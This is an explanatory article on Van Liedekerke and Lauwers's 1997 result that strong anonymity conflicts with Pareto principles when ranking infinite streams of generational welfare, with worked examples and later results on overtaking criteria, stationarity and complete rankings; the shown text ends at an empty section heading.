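# Van Liedekerke and Lauwers's "Sacrificing the Patrol": equality between infinitely many generations and the Pareto principle

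## What problem did Van Liedekerke and Lauwers take up?

In *Sacrificing the Patrol* (1997), Van Liedekerke and Lauwers examined utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that brings about the most welfare, in a world where generations follow one another without end. The article appeared in volume 13 of *Economics and Philosophy*, on pages 159 to 174. Luc Van Liedekerke was then at UFSIA, a university in Antwerp, and Luc Lauwers was at the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven.

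Later authors cite the article for an impossibility result. No one can consistently hold both that two endless futures are equally good whenever they contain the same welfare levels in a different order, and that a future is better whenever some generations gain and none lose. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, credits the 1997 article with showing that this conflict remains even if every generation has one of only two welfare levels and the second principle applies only where infinitely many generations gain.

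The article starts from an older problem in the foundations of ethics. Many people believe that they owe something to the distant future, but the usual accounts of why people owe each other anything work badly for future people, who have no power over the living and don't share a moral community with them. It is also unclear how to represent future people in John Rawls's original position, an imagined meeting at which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will turn out to be. Van Liedekerke and Lauwers point out that a rule that maximizes total or average welfare avoids these problems because it is impersonal. It counts a unit of welfare the same wherever and whenever it occurs, so present decisions automatically take future people into account.

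The temporal half of this is called time-neutrality, the view that when a person lives makes no difference to how much their welfare counts. Van Liedekerke and Lauwers name Henry Sidgwick, Arthur Pigou and Frank Ramsey among its defenders. Sidgwick held that, seen impartially, a person's happiness is worth the same whenever they live, and that utilitarians must care about posterity as much as about the people around them. Ramsey, following Pigou, gave everyone in every generation equal weight in the social total, according to HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*. Yet Ramsey used a discount rate in some of his calculations because, as Lauwers explains, the plain sum yields no unique answer when many possible paths reach an infinite total.

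### An endless sum

Suppose every generation has one unit of welfare in one future and two units in another. After n generations, total welfare is n in the first future and 2n in the second. Both totals grow without bound, and ordinary arithmetic has only one positive infinity to assign to them. Ord (2025) notes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the standard sum therefore treats the two futures as equal, although the second is better at every time.

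The same problem arises in less tidy cases. Garcia and Nelson (1994), in *The Problem of Endless Joy*, consider the decision whether to have a child this year or next. The two children would be different people with different descendants, so if humanity never dies out, the effects of the choice may continue forever, and both options may contain infinite welfare. On their account, utilitarianism works only if pleasure and pain either stop at some date or fade towards zero. Even fading may not be enough, since the levels 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. Some choices with endless effects remain easy, as the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out to Garcia and Nelson. If one act leads to a balance of pleasure at every moment forever and the only alternative leads to a balance of pain, adding up the welfare still ranks the first act higher.

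Garcia and Nelson observe that using average welfare doesn't avoid the problem, because an average is a total divided by a number of people, and here there is no finite total to divide. One can instead take the average over the first n generations and ask what value it approaches as n grows. This long-run average is 1 for the first future above and 2 for the second, so it correctly ranks the second higher. But it can miss a loss to a single generation. Ord compares a future in which every generation has one unit with a future in which the first generation has nothing and all the others have one. The long-run average is 1 for both, because a single generation's loss, spread over ever more generations, shrinks to zero.

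### Streams, reorderings and improvements

Economists state the problem using a utility stream, an infinite list of numbers (x1, x2, x3, ...) that gives the welfare level of each generation in order of time. In Lauwers's survey, each generation lives for exactly one period and the population stays constant. Each number there is the average well-being of a generation, so the model does not represent inequality within a generation.

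A permutation is a reordering of the positions in a stream that uses every position exactly once. It is finite if it moves only finitely many positions. Exchanging the first and third generations is a finite permutation, which turns (5, 3, 8, 2, 2, ...) into (8, 3, 5, 2, 2, ...). Exchanging the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on forever is an infinite permutation, which turns (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

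Anonymity principles specify which reorderings leave the value of a stream unchanged, and Pareto principles (named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) specify which gains make a stream better.

| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite anonymity | Streams that differ only by a finite permutation are equally good | (5, 3, 8, 2, 2, ...) and (8, 3, 5, 2, 2, ...) are equally good |
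| Strong anonymity | Streams that differ by any permutation, finite or infinite, are equally good | (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are equally good |
| Strong Pareto | A stream is better if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off | (3, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) |
| Intermediate Pareto | A stream is at least as good if no generation is worse off, and better if infinitely many are also better off | (2, 1, 2, 1, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) |
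| Weak Pareto | A stream is at least as good if no generation is worse off, and better if every generation is better off | (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) |

The three Pareto principles differ in how many generations must gain for a change to count as an improvement. If only the first generation gains, as in a change from (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) to (3, 1, 1, 1, ...), strong Pareto requires the new stream to be ranked better, while the other two require only that it be ranked at least as good. Wordings vary slightly in the literature. For example, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, define weak Pareto by its final clause alone, so that it covers only gains for every generation.

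The anonymity principles are attempts to state time-neutrality precisely. The economist Peter Diamond introduced the finite version in 1965, on which exchanging the welfare of the first generation with that of any other leaves the stream as good as before. Repeating such exchanges can produce any finite permutation, but finitely many exchanges can't produce a permutation that moves infinitely many generations. Someone who accepts time-neutrality therefore still has to decide whether it covers infinite permutations, and much of the later dispute is about whether it does.

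With finitely many generations, ranking welfare lists by their sum satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. Suppose three generations have welfare 1, 5 and 2. Their total is 8 in any order, as anonymity requires, and it rises if one of them gains and none loses, as strong Pareto requires. Reordering a finite list therefore cannot benefit some generations without harming others, because such a gain would raise the total and reordering leaves it unchanged. Lauwers lists three other rules that also work, including leximin, which ranks a list higher if its worst-off member is better off and compares the second worst-off if there is a tie. The argument about totals relies on a finite sum, which is not available once the list is infinite.

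### From Nelson to Van Liedekerke

Philosophers came to the problem through Mark Nelson's 1991 article "Utilitarian Eschatology". As Vallentyne (1994) puts it in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, if the future is infinite and, under suitable conditions, every available action yields the same infinite welfare, then utilitarianism seems to make every action permissible, make every action impermissible, or give no verdict. Jonathan Bennett credited Anthony Quinton with seeing the problem first, but Landesman (1995), reviewing Vallentyne's article, replied that Quinton had written of consequences that extend "indefinitely" and probably did not have an infinite future in mind.

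Peter Vallentyne had proposed a solution in 1993, which Cain (1995) quotes in full in *Infinite Utility*. On this proposal, one action produces more utility than another if and only if there is a time after which its cumulative utility is always greater, and an action is permissible if and only if no alternative produces more. The comparison uses only running totals, which are finite at every date in these examples, rather than final totals, which may both be infinite.

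Vallentyne compares the stream (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, ...) with (3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, ...). The second takes a large early lead, but the first gains one unit on it at every date from the fifth on.

| After date | Running total of (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, ...) | Running total of (3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, ...) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 13 | 22 | 21 |

The streams tie at the twelfth date with 20 units each, and the first stays ahead from then on, so Vallentyne's rule ranks it higher. The rule also correctly ranks the streams in the two comparisons where the total and the long-run average failed. A stream of two units per generation leads a stream of one unit per generation from the start, and (1, 1, 1, ...) always leads (0, 1, 1, ...) by exactly one unit.

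Economists had known rules of this type, called overtaking criteria, since the work of Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1965. According to Landesman, Vallentyne arrived at the idea independently. Landesman compared it to an endless race on a circular track, in which Achilles can be named the winner if he passes the tortoise and will never lose the lead again. But he doubted that Vallentyne should call this "more utility", since "always keeping ahead" would describe it just as well. Garcia and Nelson had made a similar objection, using the example of two people who read forever, one at two books a day and the other at one. The rule favours the faster reader, but in their view it maximizes the rate of reading, not the number of books read.

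Vallentyne answered by numbering the books. If the fast reader reads every book in turn and the slow reader reads only the even-numbered ones, the fast reader reads everything the slow one does and more. Landesman reversed the example. If the fast reader reads only the odd-numbered books and the slow reader reads them all, the slow reader's list includes the fast reader's whole list, though neither has changed pace. Which endless collection looks larger therefore depends on how one matches up their members.

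Cain found a related weakness in Vallentyne's rule. Suppose a world begins with one person, its population triples at the end of every month, and each person lives for eighty years and one month. Under the first action, everyone is free of headaches for the first month of life and has a headache for the remaining eighty years. Under the second, everyone has a headache for the first month only. If a month with a headache counts as −1 and a month without one as +1, each life totals −959 under the first action and +959 under the second, so the second is plainly better. But newcomers always outnumber their elders by at least two to one, so the first action has the higher running total at every date. After one, two and three months, the totals are 1, 2 and 5 under the first action and −1, −2 and −5 under the second. Vallentyne's rule therefore selects the first action. Cain's remedy was to compare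 the options person by person first and to use running totals only where that comparison doesn't decide between them.

This is a serious objection to counting by date, but it doesn't apply to the simple model in which each date has one generation. In the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 1995, Van Liedekerke raised an objection that does apply to that model, which is that Vallentyne's rule violates an anonymity condition central to utilitarianism. Vallentyne's own entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Infinity in ethics* (2001), contains a pair of streams that shows the violation. The first is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and the second is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Their running totals are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, ... and 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, ... The first stream leads by one unit from the second date onwards, so it is better under Vallentyne's rule. Yet it is only a reordering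 of the second stream, in which the opening 1 stays in place, the 1 at the third date moves to the second, every later 1 moves two places earlier, and every 0 moves two places later.

Finite anonymity is unaffected, because the rearrangement moves infinitely many generations. Vallentyne conceded that Van Liedekerke was right about something important, but denied that it made the rule less plausible than the standard sum. Ng (1995), in *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility*, argued that utilitarians need only the finite form of neutrality. The difficulty also arises without running totals. The two streams differ only at the second date, where the first has the higher level, so strong Pareto alone forbids calling them equal.

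The incompatibility had thus been discussed before the 1997 article. Vallentyne's 1994 paper takes both its example and its statement of the conflict from Van Liedekerke's then-forthcoming piece. It also cites Lauwers's unpublished 1993 paper, "Intertemporal Objective Functions: Strong Pareto Versus Time Neutrality", which is probably an early version of Lauwers's *Intertemporal objective functions* (1998). The two subtitles are the same except that the later one has "anonymity" instead of "time neutrality". In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024), Goodman and Lederman credit the basic conflict between strong Pareto and strong anonymity to Van Liedekerke's 1995 paper, and list proposition 1 of the 1997 article among the results that strengthen it.

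## Why does full equality between generations conflict with the Pareto principle?

No ranking of welfare streams can satisfy both strong anonymity and strong Pareto, even if 0 and 1 are the only possible welfare levels. The pair of streams that was a problem for Vallentyne's rule proves this. Raising the second generation in (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is better under strong Pareto. But the new stream is a reordering of the old one, so the two are equally good under strong anonymity.

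The reordering is possible because both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros. It moves the first 1 in the old stream to the date of the first 1 in the new stream, the second 1 to the date of the second, and so on. The zeros are matched in the same way.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of each 1 in the old stream | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Date of each 1 in the new stream | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
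| Date of each 0 in the old stream | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Date of each 0 in the new stream | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

These moves fill every date exactly once. The 1 from date 3 goes to the second generation, the 1 from date 5 replaces it, and the 1 from date 7 replaces that one. Because there is no last generation, this continues forever and every 1 that moves is replaced.

The conflict does not arise when there are finitely many generations, because the list has a last generation. With six generations, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) contains three ones and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0) contains four, so no permutation turns one into the other. Some infinite streams also avoid the conflict. No permutation turns (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) into (1, 1, 0, 0, ...), because the first has a single 1 and the second has two. For streams of zeros and ones, the conflict arises only if both zeros and ones occur infinitely often.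 With more welfare levels, Lauwers identifies another class of streams that avoid it, those that some permutation can put into an order that never decreases, such as a stream in which welfare always grows.

### What the proof assumes

Each principle applies directly to this one pair of streams, and a stream cannot be both better than another and equally good. The proof therefore doesn't assume that the ranking is complete (it compares every pair of streams) or continuous (a small change in welfare levels never causes a jump in the ranking). It also doesn't assume a welfare function, which gives each stream a number, with higher numbers for better streams.

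The conflict arises even if the ranking is not transitive. A ranking is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. In *Extended anonymity and Paretian relations on infinite utility streams*, Adachi, Cato and Kamaga (2010) studied rankings that meet only weaker conditions, such as having no cycles of strict preference. They note that strong anonymity is incompatible with any relation that satisfies strong Pareto.

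The conflict between strong Pareto and strong anonymity is harder to escape than Diamond's theorem of 1965, because giving up continuity does not resolve it. Diamond showed that no complete and continuous ranking satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, a weaker equality principle. One can answer his theorem by giving up continuity, and Lauwers describes continuity as controversial for infinite streams. Whether a ranking is continuous depends on how one measures the distance between two streams, and on one such measure every ranking is continuous.

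The order in which people live doesn't matter either. Goodman and Lederman give the proof for an infinite population with no order, in which infinitely many people have the higher level and infinitely many have the lower one. The same conflict would therefore arise if infinitely many people all lived at once.

### One generation in a hundred

Later authors differ on who first proved this basic conflict. Asheim and Zuber (2011), in *A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams*, attribute it to "Sacrificing the Patrol", while Adachi and colleagues cite Van Liedekerke's 1995 article and a separate 1997 paper by Lauwers. "Sacrificing the Patrol" is more clearly the source of the stronger version, which uses intermediate Pareto instead of strong Pareto.

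The stronger version matters because one could object to the basic proof that strong Pareto is too demanding, since a gain for one generation among infinitely many may be too small to count. Intermediate Pareto avoids this objection by requiring a strict improvement only when infinitely many generations gain. Lauwers illustrates why the conflict remains, using two streams divided into blocks of 100 generations. In the poor stream, the first generation of each block has level 1 and the other 99 have level 0. In the rich stream, the first 99 have level 1 and the last has level 0.

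Moving from the poor stream to the rich one benefits 98 generations in every block and harms none, since the first generation stays at 1 and the last stays at 0. The rich stream is therefore better under intermediate Pareto. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so the poor stream can again be rearranged into the rich one by matching ones with ones and zeros with zeros. The 99 ones in the rich stream's first block come from the first 99 blocks of the poor stream, the last of them from date 9,801. The 99 zeros in the poor stream's first block go to the ends of the rich stream's first 99 blocks, the last of them to date 9,900.

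Anyone who accepts strong anonymity must therefore judge a future in which 1% of generations have the higher level to be as good as one in which 99% do. The share of generations that gain can even approach 100%, and the matching still works. For example, the blocks can grow from 10 generations to 100, then 1,000 and so on, with a single 1 in each block of the poor stream and a single 0 in each block of the rich one. The long-run average is then 0 for the poor stream and 1 for the rich one. No finite permutation can change either average, so only an infinite permutation can turn one stream into the other.

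### When every generation gains

When the only levels are 0 and 1, weak Pareto requires a strict improvement in just one case, a change from all zeros to all ones. Permuting a stream of zeros can't produce a stream of ones, so weak Pareto is compatible with full equality. But Lauwers calls intermediate Pareto the weakest version that isn't trivial in the two-level model.

Weak Pareto can also be compatible with strong anonymity when there are infinitely many levels. If the possible levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, one can rank streams by their lowest level. No permutation changes the lowest level, so this rule satisfies strong anonymity. It also satisfies weak Pareto, because the lowest level rises whenever every generation gains. For example, if the lowest level afterwards is 5, any generation now at 5 was below 5 before.

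The argument fails if levels can keep falling without reaching a lowest one. Every generation is better off in (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) than in (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), but the first stream has no lowest level, and its levels approach 0. A rule that ranks streams by the value their levels approach from above would therefore rank the two equally. This example shows only that this rule fails, though, and another rule might rank the two streams correctly.

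An example from Fleurbaey and Michel's *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion* (2003) shows that every rule satisfying strong anonymity conflicts with the Pareto principle. In the original stream, each odd-numbered generation t has level 1/t, so these levels start at 1 and fall towards 0. Each even-numbered generation t has level 2 − 1/t, so these levels rise towards 2. In order of time, the stream begins (1, 3/2, 1/3, 7/4, 1/5, 11/6, ...). The example then lists the generations in a different order, with the odd dates running off to the left and the even dates running off to the right, and moves every level one place to the left.

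| Date | ... | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level before | ... | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/2 | 7/4 | 11/6 | ... |
| Level after | ... | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/2 | 7/4 | 11/6 | 15/8 | ... |

Every generation receives the level of its neighbour on the right, which is higher than its own. In order of time, the new stream begins (3/2, 7/4, 1, 11/6, 1/3, 15/8, ...). Every generation has gained, so the new stream is better under weak Pareto. But it contains the same levels as before, each used once, so under strong anonymity it is equally good. Every generation can gain because the row has no right-hand end. In a finite row, the generation at that end would have no neighbour to take from and would have to accept the lowest level.

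The gains shrink in both directions along the row and add up to 2, the difference between the values that the levels approach on the left and on the right. As Lauwers observes, the shift doesn't change the distribution of levels, whereas in the example of the rich and poor streams the share of zeros changes from 99% to 1%. One therefore can't dismiss the shift as a hidden change in how many generations are well off.

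Lauwers's *Ordering infinite utility streams* (2009) uses the same shift to explain which permutations cause the conflict. If odd dates have level 0 and even dates have level 1, the row reads ..., 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, .... This row contains only one step up, so moving every level one place to the left raises only the first generation's level, which again produces the basic conflict with strong Pareto. In the shift example, every place in the row is a step up, so everyone gains.

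Any permutation that contains an endless chain of this kind conflicts with strong Pareto, and Lauwers proves that no others do. A permutation without such a chain moves levels only around finite loops, and reordering the levels within a finite loop cannot benefit anyone without harming someone else.

### Which welfare levels allow both principles?

Under almost weak Pareto, a stream is better if no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. This principle is slightly stronger than Dubey and Laguzzi's version of weak Pareto. In October 2026, they proved that a welfare function can satisfy both almost weak Pareto and finite anonymity if and only if the set of possible levels contains no copy of the ordered integers.

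A copy of the ordered integers is a collection of levels arranged like ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ..., with no lowest or highest member. The possible levels contain no such copy exactly when every non-empty collection of them has a lowest or a highest member. Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra had found the same condition for weak Pareto in 2011, so the stronger principle imposes no further restriction on the levels.

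The levels 0 and 1 meet the condition, and so do the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. Dubey and Laguzzi also give a less obvious example, in which one group of levels (0, 1/6, 1/4 and so on) rises towards 1/2 and another (1, 5/6, 3/4 and so on) falls towards 1/2. Only finitely many levels lie below any level in the lower group, and only finitely many lie above any level in the upper group. In the shift example, the levels instead spread outwards from the middle, rising forever towards 2 and falling forever towards 0.

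When the possible levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, Dubey and Laguzzi's function ranks streams by counting the generations at each level. The stream with fewer generations at level 1 is better. If the numbers are equal and finite, the function compares level 2, then level 3, and so on. If both streams have infinitely many generations at the level being compared, they are equally good. To turn this ranking into numbers, Dubey and Laguzzi list benchmark patterns of counts and give them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A stream's value is the sum of the weights of the benchmarks it equals or beats.

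Counting also explains why almost weak Pareto holds. Suppose nobody loses, every generation after date 50 gains, and 7 is the lowest level after date 50 in the new stream. At most 50 generations are now below 7. All of them were below 7 before, and so was at least one generation that is now at 7. The number of generations below 7 has therefore fallen to a finite number, and the new stream ranks higher because it has the lower count at the first level where the counts differ.

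Dubey and Laguzzi's function also satisfies strong anonymity, because no permutation, finite or infinite, changes how many generations are at each level. So when the possible levels contain no copy of the integers, the function satisfies both strong anonymity and weak Pareto. When they do contain one, no ranking, complete or incomplete, satisfies both. As in the shift example, one can place the copy along the endless row and shift it by one step, so that every generation gains.

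The obstacle is less severe with finite anonymity. Complete rankings that satisfy finite anonymity and almost weak Pareto may still exist where the levels contain a copy of the integers, but Dubey and Laguzzi show that any such ranking is non-constructive, meaning that nobody can describe it explicitly.

Whether weak Pareto is compatible with strong anonymity thus depends on which welfare levels are possible. Diamond allowed every value between 0 and 1, and any such interval contains a copy of the integers. Lauwers notes that one might instead argue for a smallest unit of utility, which would make the levels discrete. For the two principles to be compatible, there must also be a lowest or a highest level, because whole-number levels that run on forever in both directions are a copy of the integers too. Even then, no rule that satisfies strong anonymity can rank the future in which 99 generations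 in every hundred do well as better than the future in which only one in every hundred does.

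## Does a weaker form of equality remove the conflict?

The conflict with strong Pareto disappears if equality between generations covers only rearrangements of finitely many generations. Ng thought utilitarians need only this weaker form, because each exchange between two generations makes a difference of zero, but infinitely many differences of zero have no determinate sum. Indifference to each exchange therefore doesn't establish indifference to an endless series of exchanges.

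The streams from the original proof show how an endless series of exchanges can produce a gain. The first exchange in (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is between the levels of generations 2 and 3, the next is between those of 3 and 5, then 5 and 7, and so on.

| Exchanges so far | Stream |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) |
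| 3 | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, ...) |

After each exchange, one odd-numbered generation bears the loss that generation 2 has escaped. After a million exchanges, it is generation 2,000,001. The stream becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), in which nobody bears the loss, only if the exchanges never stop. A finite permutation can't produce this gain because it reorders only finitely many generations.

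So Ng's position is consistent. It still needs a reason for drawing the line at finite permutations, since time-neutrality alone doesn't supply one.

### Shares of generations

Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, gives a reason to reject at least some infinite permutations. Reordering a finite population never changes a group's share of it. An infinite permutation can change this share, which Lauwers measures among the first n generations as n grows. For example, a weekly event and a yearly event both happen infinitely often, but the two situations are plainly different.

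Lauwers's example uses the levels 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which approach 1, together with a level of one million. In stream a, the generations at dates 10, 100, 1,000 and so on have the low levels, and every other generation has a million. In stream b, the generations at those dates have a million, and all the others have the low levels. Both streams contain each low level once and a million infinitely often, so they are equally good under strong anonymity. Lauwers then raises the third generation in b from 0.75 to 0.76. A rule that Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim had proposed, which satisfies strong anonymity, now ranks b above a, although almost every generation has a million in a and about 1 in b.

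The argument applies only where the order is meaningful, as it is for generations, whose order nobody chose. Without such an order, one can list the same people as 1, 2, 3, 4, ... or as 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12, .... Odd numbers make up half of the first list and a third of the second, although both lists contain the same people.

Even for generations, the argument supports a weaker restriction than Ng's. It excludes the permutation that raises the share of well-off generations from one in a hundred to ninety-nine in a hundred. But the permutation that turns (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) moves no level by more than two dates, and half of all generations are well off both before and after. Someone who accepts every permutation that preserves shares will therefore still violate strong Pareto. Lauwers suggests comparing streams first by their levels and shares, and using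 a strong Pareto criterion only to break ties.

### Two alternating futures

Ng's restriction also has a drawback. Finite anonymity and strong Pareto do not settle how (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) compares with (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), since no finite permutation turns one into the other and neither is at least as good for every generation. Yet many people would call them equally good, because both give 1 to one generation and 0 to the other in each successive pair, and differ only in the order within pairs. Lauwers regards a preference for the first stream as a form of impatience.

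The catching-up criterion has this preference. It ranks one stream at least as good as another if, in the long run, the first stream's running total never falls behind by more than an arbitrarily small amount. The running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, ... and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, .... The first stream leads after every odd date and ties after every even one, so the criterion ranks it higher. Vallentyne's rule does not, because it requires an unbroken lead.

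Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, defend the strict preference for (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) over (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). They observe that the second stream is the first postponed by one generation, with a 0 put in front. Suppose that putting a generation at level c in front instead would leave the stream as good as before. Inserting a second generation at c should then make no difference either, so (c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). These streams differ only at the first two dates, where the totals are 2c and 1. For a utilitarian, c must therefore be 1/2, so inserting 0 makes the stream worse.

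Their own criterion gives the same answer. It discounts each later generation by a factor d slightly below 1 and then lets d approach 1, so that in the limit no generation counts for less. For a given d, the first stream's advantage is 1 − d + d² − d³ + ..., which equals 1/(1 + d) and approaches 1/2.

### Reordering in blocks

Those who want to treat the two alternating streams as equal need a principle stronger than finite anonymity but weaker than strong anonymity. Lauwers proposed one, fixed-step anonymity, in *Infinite utility: Insisting on strong monotonicity* (1997). Under this principle, one may divide time into successive blocks of any fixed length, starting at the first date, and reorder the generations within every block at once. Swapping the two generations in each block of two turns (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

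Fixed-step anonymity is compatible with strong Pareto because each block is finite, so reordering a block can't make anyone in it better off without making someone else in it worse off. Combining reorderings with different block lengths doesn't create a conflict either. For example, blocks of two and blocks of three both fit evenly into blocks of six, so doing one reordering after the other only moves people within blocks of six.

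That last property is easy to lose. Suppose one also allowed exchanges between generations 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and so on. On their own, these exchanges are as harmless as those between 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. But applying first one set and then the other has this effect:

| Step | Stream |
|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) |
| Exchange 1 with 2, 3 with 4, ... | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) |
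| Exchange 2 with 3, 4 with 5, ... | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) |

The first generation has lost a unit and nobody has gained. Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger (2010), in *Intergenerational equity and stationarity*, use these two sets of exchanges to show that permutations that are each compatible with strong Pareto may be incompatible with it when combined. Fixed-step anonymity avoids the problem by allowing the first set and excluding the second, which it can do only because it counts the blocks from date 1.

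Fixed-step anonymity is not the strongest principle compatible with strong Pareto. Demichelis and colleagues construct larger families of permutations that are also compatible with it. But Lauwers proved in 2009 that a family is non-constructible if no more permutations can be added without losing this compatibility.

### What happens when the first generation drops out

Counting from date 1 creates a problem as time passes. Stationarity, a condition the economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced in 1960, requires that if two streams have the same first generation, deleting it doesn't change their ranking. Lauwers uses three streams to show that no ranking can satisfy stationarity, strong Pareto and fixed-step anonymity together.

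| Stream | Levels |
|---|---|
| a | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) |
| b | (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) |
| c | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) |
| b without its first generation | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) |
| c without its first generation | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) |

Exchanging the first two generations turns a into b, and exchanging the generations in every pair turns a into c, so all three are equally good under fixed-step anonymity. Since b and c both begin with 0, stationarity requires that they remain equally good when that first generation is deleted. The shortened c is the same stream as a, which is as good as c, so the shortened b must also be as good as c. But the shortened b is better than c for the first generation and the same for every other generation, so strong Pareto ranks it higher.

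A shorter proof, in Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, adds a generation instead of deleting one. It assumes that the alternating streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are equally good, then puts a 0 in front of both. The first becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which by assumption is as good as before. The second becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is worse than (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) under strong Pareto. The two streams are therefore no longer equally good, which violates stationarity because the same generation was added to both. The proof uses only the equality of the two alternating streams, not blocks as such, so that equality is enough to rule out either strong Pareto or stationarity.

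Asheim and colleagues argue that a society which applies the same ranking at every date needs stationarity to be consistent over time. Without it, the society could strictly prefer one of two plans today and be indifferent between them tomorrow, merely because a generation that both plans treated alike had passed. People in the future could avoid this by continuing to count from the original date 1, but that would give one date a special role, which is awkward for a principle meant to make dates irrelevant.

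Asheim and colleagues prefer to leave the two alternating streams unranked. They keep stationarity and require that reordering both streams in the same way never changes how the two compare. Goodman and Lederman study a requirement of this kind under the name permutation invariance. The requirement is weaker than anonymity because it does not require a reordered stream to be as good as the original. It rules out a strict preference between the alternating streams, because swapping the generations in every pair turns each stream into the other and would reverse the preference. Strong Pareto and stationarity together rule out calling the streams equally good, so they must be left unranked.

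The requirement also counts against overtaking criteria more generally. These rank (3/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) because the first stream's running total is always higher. Asheim and colleagues apply the same infinite permutation to both streams and obtain (0, 0, 3/2, 0, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The second stream's running total is now always higher, although each person has the same welfare as before. This reversal is hard to accept when the people have no natural order, but it is less damaging for generations, since someone who thinks their order matters need not accept the permutation.

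Stationarity is compatible with more than finite anonymity. Demichelis and colleagues construct an explicit ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and stationarity and is indifferent to certain infinite permutations, such as exchanging generation 4 with 5, 9 with 10, 16 with 17, and so on at every square number. These exchanges become rarer along the sequence, so the share of generations they affect shrinks to zero. No ranking that satisfies both conditions can be indifferent to exchanging every pair of neighbours.

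### Can a ranking compare every pair?

Finite anonymity and strong Pareto are compatible, but alone they leave many pairs of streams unranked. Economists have tried to add completeness, and four results show to what extent this is possible.

Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking satisfying both principles can be continuous in the sup metric, which measures the distance between two streams by the largest gap between them at any date. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both principles if it doesn't have to be continuous in this sense.

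Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no welfare function can represent such a ranking, continuous or not. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, note that this holds even with only two welfare levels, and they adapt the proof technique to a weaker Pareto principle. The argument for strong Pareto runs as follows.

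1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign one to each date. For any number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at every date whose fraction is below r and a 0 elsewhere.
2. Let z(r) be the same stream with one of its zeros raised to 1. By strong Pareto, z(r) has a higher value than x(r), so there is a gap between their two values on the number line.
3. Take a larger number s. The stream x(s) has infinitely many ones that x(r) lacks, whereas z(r) has only one. If that extra 1 falls where x(s) has a 0, a single exchange can move it to a date where x(s) has a 1. By finite anonymity and strong Pareto, x(s) therefore has a higher value than z(r).
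4. The gaps for different numbers r therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as there are numbers between 0 and 1. There are not, because one can list the fractions but not all the numbers.

Svensson's ranking therefore has too many separate steps to fit on the number line. This alone would not stop a planner from using it to compare pairs of streams without giving them numbers. The fourth result concerns whether anyone could carry out these comparisons.

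### Rankings that nobody can describe

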